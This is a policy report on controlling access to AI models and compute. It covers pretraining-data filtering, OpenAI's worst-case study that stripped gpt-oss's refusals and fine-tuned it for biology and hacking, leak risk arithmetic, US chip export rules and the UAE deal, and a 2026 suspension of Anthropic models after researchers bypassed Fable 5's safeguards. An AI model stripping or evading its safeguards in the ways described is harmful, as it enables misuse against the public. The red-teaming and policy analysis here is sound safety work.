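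The experiment used small models that could not compete with the best open ones of their size, so it does not show how well filtering would protect a leading model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later research that also found that undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards. The paper says nobody yet knew whether this held for models trained on biological data such as protein sequences, and it set out to measure how much computing it takes to undo filtering in protein models of several sizes.

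Other researchers expect thieves to remove a model's refusals, so they try to make the altered model less useful. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that makes a model give wrong details after somebody removes its refusals. The share of critical details that the model got right fell from 52 to 16 per cent, and stayed at about 16 per cent after two attempts to repair it with further training. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one kind of repair.

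Tse and colleagues mention research on putting selected abilities into separate modules that a provider can withhold. If this worked in large models, a provider could give the hospital one version and a trusted laboratory another. So far researchers have shown that it works only at small scale.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

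In biology, the altered model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

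The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. None of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network the failures might expose the attacker.

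Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add only a small risk, and OpenAI used their findings in deciding to release it. The company was testing its own product, so outside scrutiny matters. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods but did not assess whether the company should release the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better.

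The study also suggests that mild filtering achieves little. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. This does not contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the material is very different from removing it. A provider that says it has filtered a model's training data should also say how much it removed.

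### How much a leak adds

Wallace and colleagues relied partly on marginal risk, or added harm. The same reasoning applies to a leak, because a thief's advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up:

Head start = lag of open-weight models − age of the stolen model when it leaks

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, a model that leaks three months after release gives a thief a head start of about one month, and one that leaks after four months gives none.

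Estimates vary on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months, drawing partly on work by the research organisation Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute gave no number that summer, but wrote that the newest open-weight models were "knocking on the door" of the most advanced closed ones. The National Law Review reports two estimates by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. In May 2026, CAISI found the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier.

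| Lag | Basis | Head start if the model leaks 3 months after release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Assumption in the example above | 1 month |
| 6 months | CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 3 months |
| 8 months | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 5 months |
| 12 months | Upper end of the range that O'Brien and colleagues gave in 2025 | 9 months |

Doubling the lag from four months to eight makes the head start five times as long. A provider that relies on this argument therefore needs a fairly exact estimate of the lag, but the available estimates are imprecise.

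Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind leading models differ partly because each compares particular models at a particular time, and partly because open-weight models do better at some tasks than at others. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook the US models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, which suggests no lag. But Forkast reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while leading US models reached 28.5.

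An overall score can hide a gap like this. Before transferring the flaw-finding model, its developer should compare it with open-weight models at finding and exploiting flaws, not at general coding. All the models should be tested without safeguards, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, and say they therefore underestimated what those models could do. The true marginal risk of gpt-oss may have been even smaller than they found.

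The lag could also grow after a transfer. Citing the danger of misuse, Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then offered wider access, and published the weights last. Forkast reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to model weights. If Chinese developers delayed or stopped publishing weights, open-weight models could fall further behind even if the developers' research did not slow. A provider that had transferred weights because it expected public models to match them within four months could not get the weights back.

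The need for computing power limits who can misuse a large model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.4 terabytes. An attacker would need eighteen H100 processors just to hold it. These would cost about $450,000 at the price quoted earlier for Llama, though the attacker might rent them instead. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

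How serious a leak is depends partly on the hardware needed to run the stolen model. Few criminals could run a model as large as Kimi K3, but an equally capable model that fits on a single machine would give many more people an ability that only well-funded groups had before. Comparing the models' test scores alone would not show this difference.

A more basic objection is that the models already available may themselves be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably. If the true rate were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A second model with the same ability might add little risk, but the total risk would still be high.

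Small increases can also add up. If each new release were 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but after ten releases the danger would have grown by 63 per cent. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

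The marginal-risk argument is therefore a fairly good reason to hand over an older model if the provider has checked that public models match it at the dangerous task. The expectation that public models will probably catch up soon does not justify handing over a new one. If they take longer than expected, a copy of the flaw-finding model leaked from the water utility could be the best hacking tool available to criminals for most of a year.

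### Harm without an attacker

A recipient can also cause harm by accident. Many recipients want the weights so they can train the model further on their own data, which can weaken its safeguards even when the data is harmless. For example, if a hospital trains a model on discharge letters to teach it the house style, the model might start answering questions it used to refuse, and the hospital might not notice.

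*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared open-weight models with GPT-4o-mini, which users can train only through OpenAI's interface. Training on ordinary sets of instructions made the open-weight models less safe but GPT-4o-mini slightly safer. The researchers could see in OpenAI's log that the company had checked each new version against its usage policies before switching it on, but they could not tell which part of OpenAI's process made the difference. Each GPT-4o-mini training run cost between $17 and $38, so a small recipient could afford this form of hosted fine-tuning.

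Some safeguards survive such changes better than others. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models showed no more knowledge of dangerous biology than before. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored hazardous knowledge that earlier training was meant to remove. For an honest recipient that plans to adapt a model, filtered training data is therefore much safer than a safeguard added later.

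Filters that run alongside the model are also more useful when the recipient is an honest hospital than when it is a thief, because the hospital has no reason to switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute says they can help prevent accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated users. A provider can supply the filters along with the weights, though the recipient must then run and update them.

If many recipients build on the same model, they share its flaws. Suppose a transferred model sometimes misreads a decimal point in a drug dose. Each hospital running a local copy has to install the corrected version itself, and a hospital that has adapted the old version must repeat the adaptation and test the result. The provider will not see the errors that continue in the meantime.

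Most evidence for this kind of harm comes from tests of how models respond to harmful requests. It shows that safeguards weaken, but not how often this leads to an injury or a broken pump. The risk is probably much lower if a person reads everything the altered model writes than if the model can change valve settings itself.

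## How compute is provided and released in stages

Running a large model, even one that was leaked or donated, takes processors that few small organisations own, so governments and cloud companies can limit what a recipient does with AI by limiting its compute, even when the weights are free to download. They can rent out time on their own machines or let the recipient have its own processors, and the two arrangements leave them with very different powers afterwards.

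### Renting and owning

An operator that rents out compute can meter every hour of use, set a quota and close the account. It knows who pays and how many processors they use, though it may not know what they use them for. A recipient that owns its processors can run whatever it likes on them, resell them or let someone else use them over the internet.

An operator can cut off rented compute, but often can't take back what the recipient has already made with it. If a university rents processors for a month, trains a model and downloads the weights, it still has the model after the operator closes its account.

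For a small recipient, the choice between buying and renting processors depends partly on cost. Llama 3.1 405B needs twelve H100 processors, which cost about $300,000 to buy. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour each, the twelve would cost $30 an hour, so buying them would pay off after 10,000 hours of use, before electricity and staff. A hospital that ran the model day and night would reach that point in about 14 months. A water utility that used it 40 hours a week would need almost five years, by which time it would probably want newer processors.

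The amount of compute also determines what a recipient can do with a model. Running the model takes the least. Retraining all of its weights takes more memory, because a common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, the latest correction to it, and figures used to calculate the next correction. A model with 405 billion weights therefore needs about 6,480 gigabytes, or the memory of 81 H100s. Training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged takes much less memory.

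Training such a model from scratch is on another scale. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Task with Llama 3.1 405B | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Run it | 12 H100s |
| Retrain all its weights | At least 81 H100s |
| Train it from scratch | 16,000 H100s for 80 days, or 760 for 4.6 years |

A cap of a few hundred processors would prevent a recipient from training a large model of its own in any reasonable time, but not from running a model that somebody else had trained or removing its safeguards. Limits on compute are therefore useful for slowing the development of new models but poor at controlling what people do with existing ones.

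### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The United States has the most influence over who gets advanced processors, because its export rules cover chips that use American technology even when the seller is abroad. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system and put new controls on the weights of certain AI models. It also contained exceptions to the licence requirement and an authorisation for approved data centres.

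Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took eighteen months. Since BIS never enforced the tiers, they provide no evidence of how well such a system would work.

BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this also removed the control on model weights. The replacement regulations cover advanced processors, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

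Meanwhile, companies found a way around the older restrictions. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared they could lawfully rent time on them in a neighbouring country. BIS had encouraged this reading of the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the operator sent the user no goods, software or technology.

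### The rules in force in late 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.

The main change restricts the renting of compute. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS decides each application on its merits. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

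A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. As the table above shows, that many would take 4.6 years to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B but could run 63 copies of it at once. The rule therefore restricts training models much more than using them.

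Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could still stay below it by renting 500 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. It would struggle to train a single large model that way, but it could easily serve one to customers.

The rule also covers changes of use after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, its owner would need a licence for the rental. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future exports because BIS cannot switch off chips that have been delivered, though it can stop their owner from getting more.

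For other sales, the destination decides what the exporter needs.

| Destination | Requirement for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licence, which also applies to companies based there when they buy for use elsewhere |
| Most other countries on two US lists of security and missile concerns | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, unless the chips are for a US-headquartered company and the exporter files reports |
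| United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless BIS has approved every recipient and end user |
| Most other countries | No licence for the destination, but the data-centre rule still applies |

BIS added the five countries in the third row because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It may add others, and it threatens to impose import restrictions or a lower status in the export system on countries that tolerate evasion. The risk of diversion is only loosely related to safety capacity. For example, Singapore has far more specialists than most countries that need no licence.

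The rule does test whether a recipient knows its customers, which is one part of its capacity. An exporter must be able to show what checks a foreign data centre makes, including whether any customer has Chinese owners. Holland & Knight point out that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. A large cloud company has staff whose job is to trace ownership, but a small public data centre in Brazil might have none, so an exporter could refuse to sell to it even if all its customers were local schools.

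Lawyers dispute how far BIS's powers extend. WilmerHale note that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale see as a sign of disagreement within the government.

BIS also says that part of the restriction is not new. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and it now reads those words to cover a data centre that rents more than half its compute to such a company. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS could therefore treat the existing contracts of an operator that relied on the old advice as violations. That uncertainty may make careful companies withdraw from poorer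 markets where they can't easily check who their customers are.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has received American compute in clearer stages than most countries. It is wealthy and technically strong, and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, scored its AI strategy 17.3 out of 25, just short of the highest category. Its case therefore shows how a provider stages access for a recipient it wants to keep control over, more than how a provider helps a recipient that lacks skills.

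| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The two governments agree a framework for cooperation on AI |
| November 2025 | The United States licenses sales equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors to the Emirati company G42 |
| May 2026 | The UAE announces that a first batch of advanced chips has arrived |
| July 2026 | The United States drops the licence requirement for approved recipients |
| April 2027 | Deadline for two Emirati companies to become US companies |

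The early licences limited the quantity of chips to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). This limit was generous, since 35,000 GB300s could train Llama 3.1 405B in about 37 days even if each were no faster than an H100.

A licence only permits shipment, and deliveries took longer. On 8 May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first batch of chips had arrived and more were on the way. He gave no number, so his announcement does not show how much of the licensed quantity had arrived. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) attributes the American approval partly to assurances that the chips would not fall into the wrong hands.

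Data centres are also built in stages. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which includes a 1-gigawatt data centre known as Stargate UAE. The first part of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the whole cluster. Building in phases lets the United States see how the recipient manages one part before deciding whether to allow chips for the next, provided that it still has the power to refuse them.

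In July 2026, it gave up much of that power. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the new terms. BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and approved three kinds of recipient to get chips without a licence: Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain US-headquartered AI companies with their local subsidiaries. Everyone else still needs a licence. The exemption applies only if every end user is approved, so an approved company can't use it to buy chips for an unapproved one.

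The approval does not cover contractors to the Emirati government or companies that the government owns, and other American restrictions on particular uses and users still apply. Other companies can ask BIS for approval, which it decides case by case, considering factors that include their ability to comply with the rules and their record of doing so. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country.

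G42 and its subsidiary Core42, the two Emirati companies, must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The deadline is a weak gate because G42 can buy chips freely for about nine months before it. If G42 then missed the deadline and lost its approval, it would still have the chips it had bought.

The gate also has little to do with how safely G42 runs AI systems. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report, links the decision to the UAE's military support, including dozens of airstrikes against Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) similarly cites the UAE's support for the American campaign, along with its commitment to preventing diversion and misuse.

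Some who favour a hard line on China argued in 2025 that chip shipments to the UAE could hurt the United States in the AI race. Democrats object to the arrangement as a conflict of interest, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE national security adviser who controls G42, and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The White House has denied any conflict. Even if there is none, a provider that rewards an ally with chips will find it hard to take them away for poor security, because the ally will treat their removal as a diplomatic insult.

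Licence-free access also gives the United States fewer opportunities to check on recipients. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods that the July rule covers. Licensing delays frustrated companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI that had planned data centres in the UAE. But a licence can carry conditions, and the United States can check whether the recipient has met them when it reviews the next application.

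### The American AI Exports Program

Most countries could not negotiate a deal like the UAE's. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, offers them ready-made packages instead. Consortia of companies put the packages together, and the US government promotes them abroad.

A package must be "full-stack", meaning that it covers everything from the chips to the finished product. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists five layers:

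- hardware designed for AI
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular fields, such as healthcare

A single supplier could save a health ministry with few engineers a great deal of work, because the ministry would not have to find a model that ran on its processors or a security firm that understood both. However, replacing one layer later would be harder, since the consortium had designed the layers to work together.

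The rules for applicants favour American suppliers. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), an American company must lead each consortium, and Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the business behind the model. A hardware layer with at least 51 per cent American content by value automatically meets the domestic-content test. Chinese companies cannot join, and consortia cannot use Chinese technology in the key layers.

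A consortium can base its package on an open-weight model if an American-controlled member adapts and deploys it. This could matter to a country that wants a model in its own language, because the consortium could start from weights that the country might also be able to obtain. The consortium would still provide the hardware and support.

The Secretary of Commerce decides which proposals serve the national interest, after consulting other departments. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the criteria, which include a proposal's national-security posture (export controls, end use, cybersecurity and other ways of reducing risk) and its cybersecurity design, including how well that design matches recognised standards. Proposals are stronger if they target markets where American involvement could persuade a buyer not to choose Chinese technology.

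These criteria assess the seller's package much more closely than the buyer's ability to look after it. A package could meet every criterion and still go to a ministry with no one on duty at night to read its security alerts, unless the consortium supplied the staff or the export licence required them. The government could fix this fairly easily by asking each consortium to describe who would monitor, update and shut down the system in each target market.

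Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Department of Commerce intended to check within 14 days whether each application was complete and to decide within another 60, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). On that schedule, an application that arrived on the last day would have been decided by mid-September, but Commerce announced its selection in November.

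The government chose 33 consortia for the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program. The consortia have 19 different lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, and some companies lead several. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists priority export reviews, introductions to foreign governments and help with federal financing among the benefits.

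Selection does not guarantee a contract, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes, so the 33 selected consortia may not all lead to transfers. The programme's effect on countries with little safety capacity will depend on which of them buy and what the contracts require.

A second route opened on 30 November for consortia that form around a particular foreign deal and supply only the layers it requires. This route suits a cautious, staged transfer better than the full package does. For example, a hospital network could buy the security layer and one application first, then add hardware later if its staff had managed both well.

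### American operators and local control

American export rules also give American cloud companies an advantage. If an Indonesian hospital network buys advanced chips to use in Jakarta, the exporter needs a licence. If an American cloud company installs the same chips in its own Jakarta data centre and rents them to the network, the exporter only has to file reports. The rules therefore make renting from an American company easier than buying, though they don't forbid buying.

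This helps a weak recipient because the operator secures the building, replaces failed processors and installs updates, the tasks the hospital is least able to do. The operator can also limit the damage from a stolen account. The provider's government can require a company within its own jurisdiction to say who uses the chips.

The hospital gives up control in return. A local data centre may keep patient records inside Indonesia, but the American company is still subject to US law. The US government can order the company to report on its customers or to stop serving them. In June 2026, a US order suspended access to two of Anthropic's models. A contract with guaranteed notice would help if the company decided to leave the market for commercial reasons, but it would offer little protection against a government order.

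Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the exports programme as sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". Buyers may understand "sovereign" differently. A country can own the building, the data and even the processors and still depend on the United States for replacements, updates and permission to expand. The UAE accepted this dependence openly, and its ambassador said the country was "doubling down" on American technology and was not hedging.

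A poorer country has more reason to hedge, because it has less to bargain with. It can do so by owning only some of its compute. A hospital could rent compute for its main model and keep one machine with a small open-weight model for when the service fails. The small model would be worse, but it could run on a personal computer, so the backup would cost little. Owning a large cluster makes sense mainly for a state that has the staff to run it and services it cannot allow a foreign company to interrupt. In that case, sealed deployment reduces the risk to the provider's weights but does not prevent the chips from being resold.

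### Public compute for researchers

Governments also lend compute to researchers in their own countries, who often have expertise but little hardware. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with computing time and other resources from government agencies and companies. Researchers and teachers based in the United States apply with a description of their project. Successful applicants get a limited amount of time on a shared system rather than processors of their own.

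The pilot has a separate part, NAIRR Secure, for research that needs stronger privacy and security protection, such as work with medical records. This is a sensible division for other providers to copy. It gives hospital researchers a system suited to patient data without making a student who trains a small model on public text meet the conditions for handling that data.

Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In January 2025, the government adopted a plan to expand the resource's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. When a public system expands, machines added to a few well-run sites are easier to secure than a separate cluster at every university, because each new site needs its own guards, administrators and updates.

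Time-limited allocations are a natural form of staged access. A team can start with a small amount of compute, show what it did with it and apply for more. Access then ends without a dispute because everyone knew the end date from the start. However, a public laboratory that built a diagnostic tool on free compute may have no budget to run it afterwards, so the operator should ask at the start who will pay for that. The laboratory also keeps the weights it trained after the allocation ends, so the operator should review risky projects before they start, while it can still refuse them.

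### Sharing resources, access or proceeds

Neither programme is designed for researchers in poor countries, who are the furthest from having enough compute. Other states could help them by sharing resources, access or proceeds, which are GovAI's three options. The prices above and Anthropic's prices for Claude Mythos Preview show how differently these options would work with a budget of $1 million.

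| What is shared | What $1 million provides | What the provider can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, as processors | 40 H100s, enough to run three copies of Llama 3.1 405B | Nothing, once delivered |
| Resources, as rented compute | 400,000 H100-hours, enough to run one copy for 3.8 years | Unused hours |
| Access to a model | About 266 large software reviews at $3,750 each | Unused credit |
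| Proceeds | $1 million for any purpose | Nothing, once paid |

The table helps show why GovAI found access relatively tractable. The recipient needs no machine room, and the provider can withdraw access if something goes wrong. Access is much less useful to a state that wants its own AI industry, because software reviews do not train engineers to build models and the recipient will need to buy more compute when the credit runs out.

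Processors come closer to what such a state wants, but 40 are far too few to train a large model. A university could use them to adapt small models to local languages, which may be the better use anyway. They also need electricity, cooling and staff, so if a donor pays only for the hardware, the recipient may not be able to afford to run it.

The objection that few countries are ready to adopt advanced AI applies to resources and access, but less to money. A government could spend its share of the proceeds on power lines or training, which it may need before any processor is useful. The weakness of sharing proceeds is political, because the companies that earn the money, or the governments that tax them, would have to agree to give some of it away every year. A change of government could end the payments, just as a provider can end access by closing an account.

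In the largest arrangement in this field so far, the UAE gets access to American chips and has promised to match its investments at home with investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. A country that cannot afford such investments has to rent compute commercially, rely on donations or accept the terms of a consortium that wants its business.

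## When governments decide who may have a model

US export rules limit which chips a foreign recipient can buy. In June 2026, the US government used the same body of law to decide who could use two AI models available only over the internet. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to consult the government about who should get their most capable models first.

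### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, signed on 2 June, deals with models that are unusually good at hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Federal agencies must develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold.

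A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer could give the government access on 1 September, its first partners access on 1 October, and the public access in the new year. The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

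Section 3 of the order, which contains these arrangements, does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using the export laws it already had.

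The order also tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It does not define "appropriate" or set out what a small-town water utility must do to qualify. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a utility that the government turned down could not sue under it.

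The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear who will pay for the extra services. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers. The government is also a recipient, so it needs the safety capacity to protect what developers show it.

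### Eighteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires licences for both models, and Anthropic suspends them worldwide |
| 26 June | The department admits listed organisations to Mythos 5, and OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
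| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

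Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg account in News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

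The first letter had focused on foreigners, but the second based access to Mythos 5 on a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the main provision, which let Anthropic give the model to "entities identified in Annex A" and their foreign employees without a licence. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again too. An Indian engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos, while an American at an unlisted company still could not. Fable remained unavailable to everyone until the Commerce Department lifted all the controls four days later.

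Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the suspension was necessary. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. It also found that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If these findings are correct, the bypass added almost no risk. The administration said that Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously.

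Anthropic is an interested party, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The government has not published comparable evidence. Anthropic's tests concern one narrow bypass, so they can't rule out a broader one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

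Neither side could cite an agreed rule for when a bypass is serious enough to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first measure.

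### Whether using a model is an export

The 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence. An article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq identifies two legal grounds for it: a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Lutnick cited that danger for China, Russia and other countries, as Freifeld reported for Reuters from a copy of the letter.

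The second ground fits the order poorly. The regulation covers military intelligence users in certain countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including a nurse in Canada or a programmer in Japan. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Under the rules, a company that releases technology to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export", even if it sends nothing abroad. But a foreign engineer who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code.

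The department's earlier positions mostly support the critics. In 2016, it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the department's website. The pending bill on remote access, which the department had backed, also supports the critics.

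The department could answer that users can sometimes extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. It argues that the mere possibility of extraction should not turn access to a model into a release either. This is a good argument, though Anthropic has weakened it by warning that Chinese laboratories have already distilled its models.

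The government has stronger legal power over weight transfers than over hosted access, because giving a foreign person direct access to weights probably does release the technology. In practice, though, hosted access is easier to stop. The government got a hosted model switched off within hours on doubtful legal authority, but no such order could have disabled a readable copy of the weights that a foreign hospital already held.

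No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case ended after access returned. The November rule on rented compute doesn't settle the question either, because it applies the licence to chip shipments, not to a model's answers.

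The process behind the letter was also short. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to. Even a lawful decision can be a poor one if nobody outside the department checks the evidence. If consulted, CISA or the NSA might have recognised that other models could do the same thing, or known of a threat that justified the order.

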